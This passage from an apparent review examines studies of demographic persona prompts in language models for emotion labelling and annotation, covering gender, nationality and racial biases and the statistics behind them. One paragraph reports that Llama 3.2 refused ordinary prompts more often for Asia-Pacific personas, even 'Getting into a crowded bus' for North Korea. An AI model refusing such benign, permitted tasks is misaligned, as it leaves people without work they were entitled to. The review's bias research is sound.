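Both personas received the same events, so the differences come from the gender in the prompt. For these six emotions, the gender difference went in the same direction in all five models, but its size varied widely. Llama 2 70B chose anger 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral's counts were 3,109 and 2,608. For guilt and shame, the direction varied by model. Llama 2 7B, for example, chose shame more often as a woman, while the other four chose it more often as a man.

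One of the events was "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." Llama 2 7B answered "sadness" when prompted as a woman and "anger" when prompted as a man. The person who had the argument was a woman, and she had reported anger.

Every run specified a gender, so the experiment cannot show whether "man" makes the model attribute more anger or "woman" makes it attribute less. The prompts' wording may also encourage caricature. One prompt told the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", an instruction that might lead a human actor to exaggerate too.

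### Why finding 93% of men's anger is not insight into men

Different answers for men and women would be reasonable if they matched what men and women reported. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues checked whether they did with Llama 2 13B, using the gender of each ISEAR respondent and restricting the answers to ISEAR's seven emotions. Among events that the respondents had labelled anger, the model chose anger for 93% of the men's and 49% of the women's. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the model identified anger much better in men than in women.

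The pattern is reversed for precision, with 51% of the model's anger labels correct for men and 81% for women. The table converts these percentages into counts for 100 events from each gender in which the person really felt anger.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Events the respondent labelled anger | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, events the model labelled anger | 93 | 49 |
| Other events the model labelled anger | 89 | 11 |
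| Total anger labels from the model | 182 | 60 |

If the model labels an event anger when its anger score passes a threshold, lowering that threshold for men catches more of their real anger but also mislabels events that made them sad, ashamed or disgusted. The model wrongly labeled about 15% of men's non-anger events as anger, compared with about 2% of women's, and ISEAR has about six non-anger events for every anger event. Better knowledge of men would have raised recall without so many false alarms.

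F1 was 0.66 for men's anger and 0.61 for women's, a far smaller gap than the one in recall. The remaining gap may mean that the men's angry events were slightly easier to recognise.

Sadness shows the same shift, but toward women. The model found 98% of the women's sad events, but only 46% of its sadness labels for women were right. For men, it found 88% of the sad events, and 85% of its sadness labels were right. F1 was therefore lower for women (0.63) than for men (0.86), even though the model associated sadness with women.

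ISEAR asked respondents for an event for each of the seven emotions, so men and women contributed about equal numbers of angry events. This check therefore can't show whether men or women get angry more often in daily life. It also can't show whether a man and a woman would feel the same about an event, because each event has only one respondent. It does show that the model's extra anger labels for men were mostly wrong for these events.

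### Shame for China, anxiety for the United States

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, repeated the experiment with nationality. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on all 7,665 ISEAR events, using 110 countries, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups.

The models assigned shame more often to Asia-Pacific personas, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to African ones. They assigned embarrassment and regret more often to Western European personas, and frustration and disgust more often to Eastern European ones. Most of these differences were statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of answers, even a trivial difference would be significant.

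The models' explanations are more revealing than the significance tests. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 chose shame when answering as a Chinese person, and its explanation referred to Confucian values of family unity. Answering as an Indian, it chose frustration, with the explanation that family expectations make heated discussions common. Answering as an American, it chose anxiety about the relationship. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that many explanations followed the textbook contrast between collectivist and individualist societies. That contrast comes from research in cultural psychology, but it describes averages and may not fit a particular couple at all.

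Llama 3.2 also refused to answer more often for Asia-Pacific personas (6.0% of prompts, against 3.3 to 3.8% elsewhere). It refused even "Getting into a crowded bus" when the persona was from North Korea. Dropping refusals would remove more data from some countries than others.

To compare the models' answers with real reports, the researchers restricted the models to ISEAR's seven emotions and scored them on reports from the 16 countries in their version of the dataset. The models correctly identified 85 to 98% of joyful events, depending on the country. They identified between 33% (Sweden) and 66% (Malawi) of anger events, and between 20% (Australia and the United States) and 65% (Malawi) of shame events.

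These scores measure recall, so they have the same weakness as the 93% for men's anger. A model that answered "shame" more often for Malawians would score well on Malawian shame even if it understood them no better. The respondents in each country also described different events, some perhaps more clearly than others. Giving the model the same descriptions with no nationality, or with the wrong one, would separate the effect of the persona from the difficulty of the text.

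Kamruzzaman and colleagues then told the model the person's gender as well as their nationality. They report that this mostly raised accuracy for emotions that fit gender stereotypes, namely anger and disgust in men and sadness and fear in women. However, the published accuracy for men's anger rises by exactly 0.05 in 15 of the 16 countries. Independent groups of respondents would be very unlikely to produce identical gains, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

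### Much smaller shifts in later tests

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, found almost no difference in the emotions that models attributed to men and women. They took 1,000 program-written captions for photographs of people and made versions that differed only in the person's gender. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, then chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

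The researchers compared how often each model chose each emotion for men and for women. Only 4 of the 155 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would normally produce about eight. None of the four involved GPT-5 mini. The test was probably too cautious, because it treated the two versions of each caption as unrelated texts. It also compared totals, so changes in opposite directions on different captions could cancel out. But it would still have detected a two-to-one gap in a commonly chosen emotion.

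Herbert and colleagues then tested ways of removing gender bias from Mistral 7B and concluded that meaningful reductions require extra training. However, their results show very little gender bias in the model before they applied any of these methods.

The results may differ from those of *Angry Men, Sad Women* because the models are newer, but small older designs such as TinyLLaMA also showed no clear gender gap. The difference in task may matter more. Herbert and colleagues asked what another person felt and allowed several emotions, so a model could list both anger and sadness. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told the model to take the role of the person and choose one emotion, so a slight preference for one emotion can change the label.

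*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) also found small shifts, although its summary describes the effect of demographics as profound. The study built 315 personas from eight cultures, four genders and six age groups, and a persona could omit any of these three attributes. Four models read 300 ISEAR events with the emotion words hidden and named the emotion of a user with each persona. The user was describing an event they had lived through, so the author and the experiencer were the same person.

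Malik and colleagues converted each answer into intensities for eight basic emotions, using a dictionary in which "angry", for example, scores 0.824 for anger. For Llama 3 70B, adding "male" on its own lowered the average anger score by 0.005, which is equivalent to about 2 of the 300 answers changing from "angry" to a word that scores zero for anger. When the persona also included age and culture, adding "male" raised the score by 0.003. The researchers take such reversals as evidence that combining attributes can overturn the expected pattern, but shifts this small could easily change sign for many other reasons.

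Culture had a somewhat larger effect. A Confucian persona lowered Llama's anger score by 0.035 alone and 0.041 in combination, equivalent to about one fewer "angry" in every 20 answers. (The paper's text gives a drop of about 0.40 in emotion intensity for this culture, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) This decrease contradicted the survey data that the researchers used as a human baseline. The models also failed to reproduce the high anger in the survey data for African-Islamic countries.

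### How personas react to headlines

In the newest of these studies, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) found a consistent difference between personas of different races. They had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano react to news headlines as 12 people, who were Black, White or Asian, male or female, and 25 or 60 years old.

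Each persona rated its reaction to 300 false and 300 true headlines on six three-step scales, one of which was angry, neutral or calm. In separate runs, the researchers added to the prompt that the headline had been confirmed as false or true. To filter out ratings that depended on the order of the options, they tried all six orders and kept a rating only if at least four orders produced it.

In 82 of the 84 significant comparisons, ratings were more negative for Black personas than for White ones. Both exceptions were Claude's ratings of headlines labelled false. For true headlines, the median odds ratio was 0.68 when the headlines were unlabelled and 0.61 when they were labelled. An odds ratio of 0.61 means that if half of the ratings for White personas were neutral or better, about 38% of those for Black personas would be. Ratings for women and Asian personas were also mostly more negative,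 while the effect of age changed direction between models.

Headlines about racism might justify a racial difference in ratings, so two of the researchers marked the 42 headlines that concerned race, immigration or policing. Removing them barely changed the results. Black personas still received significantly more negative ratings in 80 of the 92 usable comparisons, which suggests a general association between "Black" and negative emotion rather than a response to particular news.

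The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show whether Black and White readers would react differently to these headlines. A researcher who used such personas in place of readers would find a racial gap without knowing whether it exists among real readers. AlDahoul and colleagues warn against using the study as evidence about real groups.

The persona mattered less where the situation strongly suggested one reaction. When false headlines were labelled as false, almost all of Claude's answers on four of the six scales were positive, and on each of those scales only 3 to 9 of the 300 headlines were rated differently for different personas. The other models' ratings could still differ by persona. GPT's Black–White gap in confidence grew from 0.14 to 0.59 points, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the label was added to false headlines.

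Studies that have human reactions for comparison give some support for using personas. In *Outraged AI* (2025), an experiment on how people punish unfairness, four models each role-played 1,017 real participants. With personas, the link between simulated emotions and behaviour was closer to the human pattern than without them. But these personas included five psychological measures as well as age and gender, so the demographic details may have contributed little.

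Matching an average is also easier than matching individuals. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) compared synthetic personas with real Facebook reactions and found similar average patterns. However, the personas exaggerated how divided people were over a morally charged event, and older and very conservative personas varied too little among themselves. *Persona-E$^2$* (2026) gave models people's personality profiles and found that the models identified the general area of emotion but missed the exact label, which is usually what matters in emotion annotation.

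### Seven attributes in every combination

Most studies use one or two attributes, so they don't show whether others would have worked better. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried all 127 combinations of the seven attributes that ISEAR records: gender, age, country, religion, field of study, and each parent's occupation. They tested five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with three versions of each prompt.

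The table shows accuracy in per cent. The fourth column averages the results of the seven prompts that contained one attribute each.

| | No attributes | Age only | Field of study only | Average single attribute | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.6 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.0 | 55.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 55.4 |
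| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 35.7 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 30.1 |

Including the person's age in the prompt raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 points before rounding and Qwen's by 3.8. Llama's accuracy rose by about one point at most, when the prompt gave four or five attributes including age and the mother's occupation. Every demographic prompt lowered the accuracy of Gemma and DeepSeek.

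Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim recommend including age in prompts for Mistral and Qwen, but it is hard to see how age could be so informative when about 79% of the respondents were between 18 and 24. Knowing that someone was 21 rather than 20 barely helps to predict whether an event made them angry or ashamed.

The wording of the prompt explains most of Mistral's gain better than the demographic details do. The baseline prompt asked the model to rate the text, while the demographic prompts asked how a person with certain attributes would rate it. Each attribute improved Mistral by between 8 and 13 points, including almost 11 for the father's occupation. Because such different attributes helped by similar amounts, the likely cause is the wording their prompts share. A placebo attribute, such as Schäfer and colleagues' house number, would test this directly.

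The demographic prompts also combine two kinds of persona, the person who felt the emotion and a reader. ISEAR's attributes and labels come from the person who lived through the event, but the prompts ask the model how a reader with those attributes would judge a description of it.

Adding age lowered Gemma's score by 4 points, adding country by 25 and adding field of study by 31. Gemma's prompts had the same form whichever attribute they contained, so wording cannot explain these differences. Age may have done best in four of the five models only because it interfered least with their labeling.

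Measurements inside Gemma fit this explanation. The researchers recorded which internal units were most active as each model answered, with and without each attribute. The more an attribute changed this set of units, the lower Gemma's accuracy, with a correlation of −0.98 across the seven attributes. Field of study changed the set most and age least. The pattern was similar but weaker in Llama (−0.77), and the other three models showed no significant relation. These are correlations, and the researchers did not alter the units to see whether accuracy recovered.

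### Three measures that did not predict what would help

Researchers would like to know in advance which attributes to include in a prompt. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim calculated three properties of each attribute from the human data alone and compared these properties with the models' accuracy.

The first was how strongly each attribute influences the label. They trained a simple classifier to predict the emotion from demographics alone, then measured how much each attribute changed its predictions. Country had the most influence, with 22% of the total, and gender the least, with 8%. For ISEAR, however, the total itself is very small. Given the survey's design, knowing that an event came from a Swedish woman gives almost no clue to which of the seven emotions she reported.

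The second measure, learnability, was the accuracy of a classifier that was given the text as well as the attribute and could weight each word differently for each group. For example, "shouted" could count more strongly towards anger for men than for women. Accuracy ranged only from 53.4% for gender to 57.7% for country. The published scores don't include the same classifier without demographics, so they don't show how much any attribute improved accuracy over the text alone.

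The third measure, directional coherence, shows whether words affect the choice of label in the same direction across groups. The researchers took the 200 most influential words for each attribute, ranked them by weight within each group, and averaged the rank correlations between every pair of groups. The correlation is positive if the words that count most towards a label for men also count most towards it for women, and negative if they count against it for women. For emotion, the average was 0.36 for country, 0.28 for age and −0.09 for gender.

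Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim argue that a model can use an attribute more easily when its groups agree. But the model also needs the attribute less in that case. If the same words signal anger in every country, it can recognize the anger without knowing the country. Knowing the group helps most when the same words mean different things in different groups, which is where coherence is low.

None of the three measures predicted the emotion results well. Across the seven attributes, the rank correlation between signal size and accuracy ranged from −0.29 to 0.29, depending on the model. For learnability it ranged from −0.67 to 0.34, and in three models the more learnable attributes tended to give worse results. With only seven attributes, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, and none did. Coherence ranked country and field of study above age, although both harmed Gemma's results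 far more than age did. The researchers acknowledge that their measures do not explain the emotion results.

### Do more attributes hurt?

The emotion results do not fit the paper's overall conclusion well. The paper, subtitled *When More Attributes Hurt LLM-Human Agreement*, concludes that one to three attributes work best and that the full set never helps. But the full set improved Mistral by almost 12 points over the baseline and Qwen by 2. With Mistral, the full set also beat every combination of two to six attributes. Llama did best with four or five attributes.

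The researchers plotted the results in the usual way, showing the best combination they found for each number of attributes. This also favours the middle of the range, because there are 35 ways to choose three of the seven attributes but only one way to choose all seven, so the best set of three has more chances to score well.

The effect is easy to calculate if the number of attributes makes no difference. Suppose all 127 combinations have the same average accuracy, and their scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

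| Number of attributes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 7 | 21 | 35 | 35 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| Expected lead of the best one, in points | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0 |

The best scores rise towards three and four attributes and then fall, even though adding attributes neither helped nor hurt. Real combinations share attributes, so their scores would not be independent and the numbers would differ. Comparing the best scores would be biased even without random error. If some attributes help and others harm, the best of the 35 triples can leave out the harmful ones, but the full set includes them all.

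Comparing averages avoids this problem, and the published figures allow one such comparison. Including all seven attributes beat the average single attribute by 1.6 to 8.5 points in four of the five models, but did 0.7 points worse in DeepSeek. Including all seven would therefore usually have worked better than picking one at random.

However, selection does not fully explain the results. Age alone beat the full set in all five models, by 0.1 points in Llama and 6.2 in Gemma, and for Mistral and Qwen it also beat the best of the many larger combinations. Those combinations had more chances to produce the best score, so adding facts to age probably made results somewhat worse for these two models. The evidence supports the claim that extra attributes can worsen results when a prompt already contains the least disruptive one, which is narrower than the subtitle's claim.

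A stronger test would choose the best combination of demographic details of each size on half of the respondents and score it on the other half. It would also report the average for each size and include a baseline with matching wording. For a model that nobody has tested in this way, leaving demographics out is the safer choice. Gemma and DeepSeek did best without them, and Llama scored only about a point lower than with the best of 127 alternatives.

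## Asking the model to answer as an annotator from a given group

With an annotator persona, researchers prompt a model to judge a text as an annotator from a given group would. The best tests of these prompts use labels for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy rather than emotion. Such a test needs several labels per text from each group and the age, gender or race of every annotator, and few emotion datasets have both.

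The results are mostly discouraging. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, personas barely changed agreement with the annotators on average, and they reduced agreement with Black annotators. Models do better when asked to estimate a group's opinion than when asked to answer as one of its members.

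### Two tests with emotional reactions

*iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025) comes closest to an emotion test. It collected the self-reported reactions of 291 people in the UK to 2,899 Facebook news posts, with about five people per post. A survey of the participants' demographics, politics, news habits, personality and emotional reactivity produced 47 variables per person. Hu and Collier then asked models to predict how 30 of these people had rated their own arousal on a seven-point scale. Adding a person's survey answers to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 7%, but accuracy stayed at around 40%. The answers still helped when the prompt also contained 32 of the person's earlier ratings.

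Demographics may have contributed little to this gain, because they made up only part of the survey. The 47 variables explained 15.2% of the variation in arousal ratings, slightly more than the posts did (13.1%). By a rough calculation, about 3 of those 15 points are due to chance, since 47 variables unrelated to the ratings would explain that much when fitted to 291 people. The participants also reported their own feelings, which probably differ more between people than judgements of what a writer felt.

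In *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used personality profiles instead of demographic ones. They asked 36 annotators aged 18 to 25 how they felt on reading each of 3,111 events. GPT-5.1's first choice of emotion was right 29% of the time without a profile, 27% with one, and 31% with a profile and an instruction to reason step by step. The published breakdown is consistent with a sample of 100 events, in which case the gaps would be two to four events.

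### Scoring a model against a group's ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues used 7,210 English texts with 43,402 ratings on five-point scales. Annotators had rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. The researchers gave each model the same question and five lettered answers, with or without a line stating one or two of the annotator's attributes (gender, age, race and education). They recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter and compared this distribution with the ratings from annotators with those attributes.

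Jensen-Shannon divergence would be a poor measure here because it ignores the order of the scale. It treats "not offensive" and "slightly offensive" as just as different as "not offensive" and "very offensive". Occhipinti and colleagues used the earth mover's distance (EMD) instead, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so their score is:

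s = 1 − EMD / 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The paper's example is a Reddit comment criticising male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
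| Llama 70B, man profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both groups have an average rating of 2.5, so comparing averages would not show that the men agreed with one another and the women did not.

The EMD is easiest to calculate from running totals. After each of the first four ratings, the men's totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and Llama's totals without a profile are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The differences are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01. They add up to an EMD of 0.97, so the score is 1 − 0.97/4, or 0.76. With the man profile, the score rises to 0.91. Against the women's ratings, the same calculation gives 0.64 without a profile and 0.67 with the woman profile.

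Both profiles raised the score, but the woman profile did not make Llama answer much like these women. With that profile, Llama's average rating fell from about 3.5 to 1.2, far below the women's average of 2.5. It also gave no weight to the top of the scale, where one of the four women had put the comment. Llama's answer with the *man* profile would have matched the women better, scoring 0.80. Without a profile, Llama had rated the comment more offensive than either group did, so almost any reduction in its rating would have improved both scores.

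Groups this small also limit what the score can measure. The average text has six ratings, and for many texts only one Black or Asian annotator gave a rating. Suppose a group's true opinions were split like the women's in the table, but only one random member had rated the text. A model that reproduced the split exactly would score 0.56 on average, while one that always answered "not offensive at all" would score about 0.63. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also checked how often a model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. On that measure, the profile's effect had the same direction as on the original score for 14 of the 16 groups.

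### Whose ratings a model matches by default

Without a profile, the instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.047, which put their ratings about a fifth of a scale point further from Black annotators' ratings. Across the three tasks combined, every model came closest to college-educated annotators. The annotators' gender made almost no difference.

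There were more White annotators, so their ratings form a smoother distribution that is easier to match. When the researchers kept only one random rating per group for each text, the gap between White and Black annotators shrank but remained in every instruction-tuned model. Results by education were less consistent. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closest to annotators with a high-school education or less.

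Proprietary models showed a similar racial gap. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on comments and emails from the same source. Both models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by 0.19 to 0.22 scale points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 on politeness. Neither model showed a significant gender difference. According to Schäfer and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that most models were closer to White annotators' judgements than to those of Black and Asian annotators.

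Which group a model agrees with more by default depends on the task, and a gender difference did appear for sexism. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 7,958 tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by three women and three men. All five models agreed more with the women. GPT-4's Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.365 with women and 0.325 with men.

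*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models with annotators from around the world on harmful content. In most comparisons, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. About 29% of these women and 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with the 25% expected by chance. These shares hardly changed across models or when the researchers profiled the models on different datasets, so the measure may partly reflect the annotators' own rating habits.

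Any fixed way of labelling, even giving every comment a 2, will be closer to some groups' ratings than to others', so these results are not evidence that a model has a White or a female point of view. Schäfer and colleagues found that annotators' demographics explained little of the distance between their ratings and the models'. The practical risk is that small errors in the same direction add up. A dataset labelled entirely by one such model would represent Black annotators' judgements slightly less well throughout.

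### Personas that move the ratings the wrong way

In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, profiles describing a Black annotator made models match Black annotators less well, so they did not close any gap that exists by default. Across all profiles, the average effect on the 12 instruction-tuned models was almost zero, both because five models improved, five got worse and two stayed the same, and because the effects on different groups cancelled out. Profiles slightly improved the match with White annotators and men, but reduced it with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop in the study was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness.

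The table shows how much each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average annotator's, and how much the profile changed the models' ratings. Differences are given as fractions of the scale's full range, so 0.05 is a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

| Offensiveness | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
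| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |

Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average. The Black profile also raised instruction-tuned models' ratings, but by about 50% more than the real difference. Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, yet the woman profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles bring out a stereotype that women and Black people take more offence.

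The match with Black annotators probably got worse because the models' ratings were already too high, so raising them further moved them away from every group. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness rating, the more the match fell (a correlation of −0.93). Exaggeration alone would not have worsened the match. If the models had started at the average annotator's rating, a shift of 0.080 would have brought them closer to Black annotators, from 0.052 too low to 0.028 too high.

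The same mechanism had the opposite result for politeness. Without a profile, the models rated the emails at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for the annotators. Profiles tended to raise the models' ratings and so improve the match. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. For instance, Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than average, but the Asian profile made instruction-tuned models rate them as more polite.

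The sexism study independently supports this explanation. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues asked each model to label the tweets as a woman and as a man. They describe the effects as inconsistent and unpredictable, but in all five models, the persona that agreed better with women also agreed better with men. GPT-4's agreement with men, for example, was 0.360 when it answered as a woman and 0.336 when it answered as a man. Changing the persona raised or lowered a model's agreement with both genders together, instead of moving its labels towards one of them.

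Average scores can hide these problems. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also tested offensiveness and found that race was the only attribute that improved agreement, which it did for Qwen and Mistral. This result is compatible with the harm to Black annotators that Occhipinti and colleagues found. Schäfer and colleagues drew a sample of these comments in which 75% of the ratings came from White annotators and 12% from Black annotators. A race profile could therefore raise overall agreement while worsening the match with Black annotators.

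On politeness, the same prompts clearly reduced agreement. Adding race to the prompt lowered Llama's weighted kappa from 0.349 to 0.252 (weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses). On toxicity, the best combinations of attributes did better than the unconditioned prompt in four of the five models, with a gain of almost 0.05 for Mistral. But that dataset's eight attributes allow 255 combinations, so some of the gain is probably luck.

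### Why base models responded differently

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers train it further on requests and preferred answers to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind that people normally use. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the effect of profiles on both versions of 11 models. Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models and, on average, improved the match with every group.

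Base models spread their probability across the five ratings much more evenly than instruction-tuned ones, which could have produced the gain artificially. The researchers ruled this out by counting only each model's most likely rating, which raised the average gain from 0.014 to 0.032.

The gain is still weak evidence that base models understand the groups better. The base models started 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned models, so they had more room to improve. They had also overestimated how offensive the comments were, and nearly every profile lowered their ratings, as the table above shows. Lowering the ratings helped regardless of which group the profile named.

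Comparing two profiles removes any shift they share. The next table shows the Black figure minus the White figure, first for the annotators and then for the models.

| Black minus White | Annotators | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

Base models reproduced the real difference on offensiveness almost exactly, while instruction-tuned models exaggerated it. The instruction-tuned models were closer on intimacy, and both kinds got the direction wrong on politeness, so neither kind is reliable. The Black profile also reduced the match with Black annotators on intimacy by 0.018, which shows that a model can get the difference between two groups right and still match one of them less well.

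The two versions of each model share their original training, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven effects. This stage may teach models to be careful about offensive content, and naming a minority group may make them more careful still. That would fit the finding that the harm is concentrated on offensiveness. Testing this explanation would require versions of a model saved before and after its safety training.

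### Placebo prompts

Schäfer and colleagues used placebo prompts to check how much of a persona's effect comes from the extra text alone. Their demographic prompts gave the annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompts had the same form but gave a height, a star sign, a house number, something the person enjoyed and a favourite colour, all chosen at random.

The demographic prompts changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points on offensiveness and 0.25 on politeness, compared with prompts that gave no information about the annotator. The placebo prompts also changed the ratings substantially, sometimes more than the demographic prompts did, especially on offensiveness. A change in ratings when the prompt mentions a 60-year-old woman is therefore not enough to show that her age or gender caused it.

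However, the placebo changes were about the same whichever height or house number the prompt gave, while some demographic changes varied with the attribute. For example, Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points when the prompt gave the annotator's age as 18 to 24, and by 0.26 when it gave an age over 65. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompts have a more systematic effect than irrelevant details.

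That conclusion is about how much the ratings changed, and a systematic change can still reflect a stereotype. Schäfer and colleagues did not report whether demographic prompts brought the ratings closer to the annotators' own than placebo prompts did, which is the comparison that matters for annotation. They also ran each prompt only once, at default settings under which a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the unconditioned prompt would show how much of the change was random.

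Other studies confirm that wording matters about as much as the persona. According to Schäfer and colleagues, Beck and colleagues (2024) found that a prompt's phrasing changed results more than demographic details did. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their experiment as an interview, in which the annotator's attributes appeared as the model's own answer to a question. For instruction-tuned models, the interview format reduced the benefit of profiles by an average of 0.020 and made their effect slightly negative for all 16 groups.

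### Training on annotators' past labels

Models may lack examples of how different groups label. *Beyond Demographics* tested this by training Llama 3 8B on annotators' past labels. Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets, which together contain 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators and cover intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained separate versions on the text alone, on the text with the annotator's demographics, and on the text with the annotator's ID number. Each version then predicted individual annotators' labels.

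For new texts labelled by annotators the model had seen in training, adding the annotators' demographics improved predictions over the text alone. Adding their identification numbers improved predictions much more, and adding both worked no better than adding the numbers alone. For annotators the model had not seen in training, neither demographics nor identification numbers helped.

The demographics did not help with new people, although they should have if the model had learned how age or race affects labels. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using some profiles to identify individual annotators. For example, if only one annotator in a dataset is an Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, her profile is enough to identify her. To check, they compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who shared a common one. The gains from demographics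 were largest for the annotators with unique profiles and close to zero for the others.

If a study reports a benefit from detailed profiles after training, but its test includes no one from outside the training data, the model may have memorised individuals. The same caution applies less strongly to *iNews*, whose 47 variables probably describe most participants uniquely.

The models did come closer to the real spread of ratings when they had annotators' identification numbers, particularly on texts that divided people. A project with a stable team of annotators could train a model on each person's past labels and use it to predict where they will disagree. The project would first have to collect labels from every new annotator, and the model would learn about those individuals rather than the groups they belong to.

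Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a model may have little to learn from demographics. They cite earlier work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in labels on several language tasks.

### Estimating what a group thinks

Models seem to do better when asked to predict a percentage. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared the models' answers with the judgements of at least 50 people from the group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group.

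For women's opinions, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements of the comment. This is a useful result, because many annotation projects pay for only three labels per text. It is also less demanding than it sounds. One woman's judgement is either yes or no, so it is a very noisy guide to the percentage. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, the average of k women's answers has a typical error of:

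√(0.7 × 0.3 / k)

This gives a typical error of 46 percentage points for one woman, 26 for three and 20 for five, so a model that is as accurate as three to five women is still typically off by 20 to 26 points on a comment like this. The model's estimate has the advantage of not depending on which few women happened to answer. But its errors come mainly from bias, so asking it again does not remove them, whereas adding more women keeps improving the average.

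Whether models did better or worse than people depended on which model was used. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made it less accurate. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning tended to make models apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say. Ni and colleagues saw something similar when reasoning models predicted disagreement about emotion.

Accuracy was also lower for less common groups, such as Black annotators compared with White annotators, and for narrower groups, such as college-educated Black women compared with college-educated people in general. A model can estimate women's opinions well without knowing anything specific about women, because women and men agree about most comments. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates captured how groups differed on each comment. Humans estimated the differences between men and non-binary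 people significantly better than most models did.

Amin and colleagues' results are compatible with the failure of personas. Occhipinti and colleagues asked a model to answer as one member of the group and scored the whole spread of its answer, while Amin and colleagues asked directly for the group's average. Only Amin and colleagues told the model what they wanted to know. If a project needs a group's view and can't recruit its members, asking for a percentage is the better option, provided the group is large and the project has some real labels to check the answers against.

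### What may carry over to emotion

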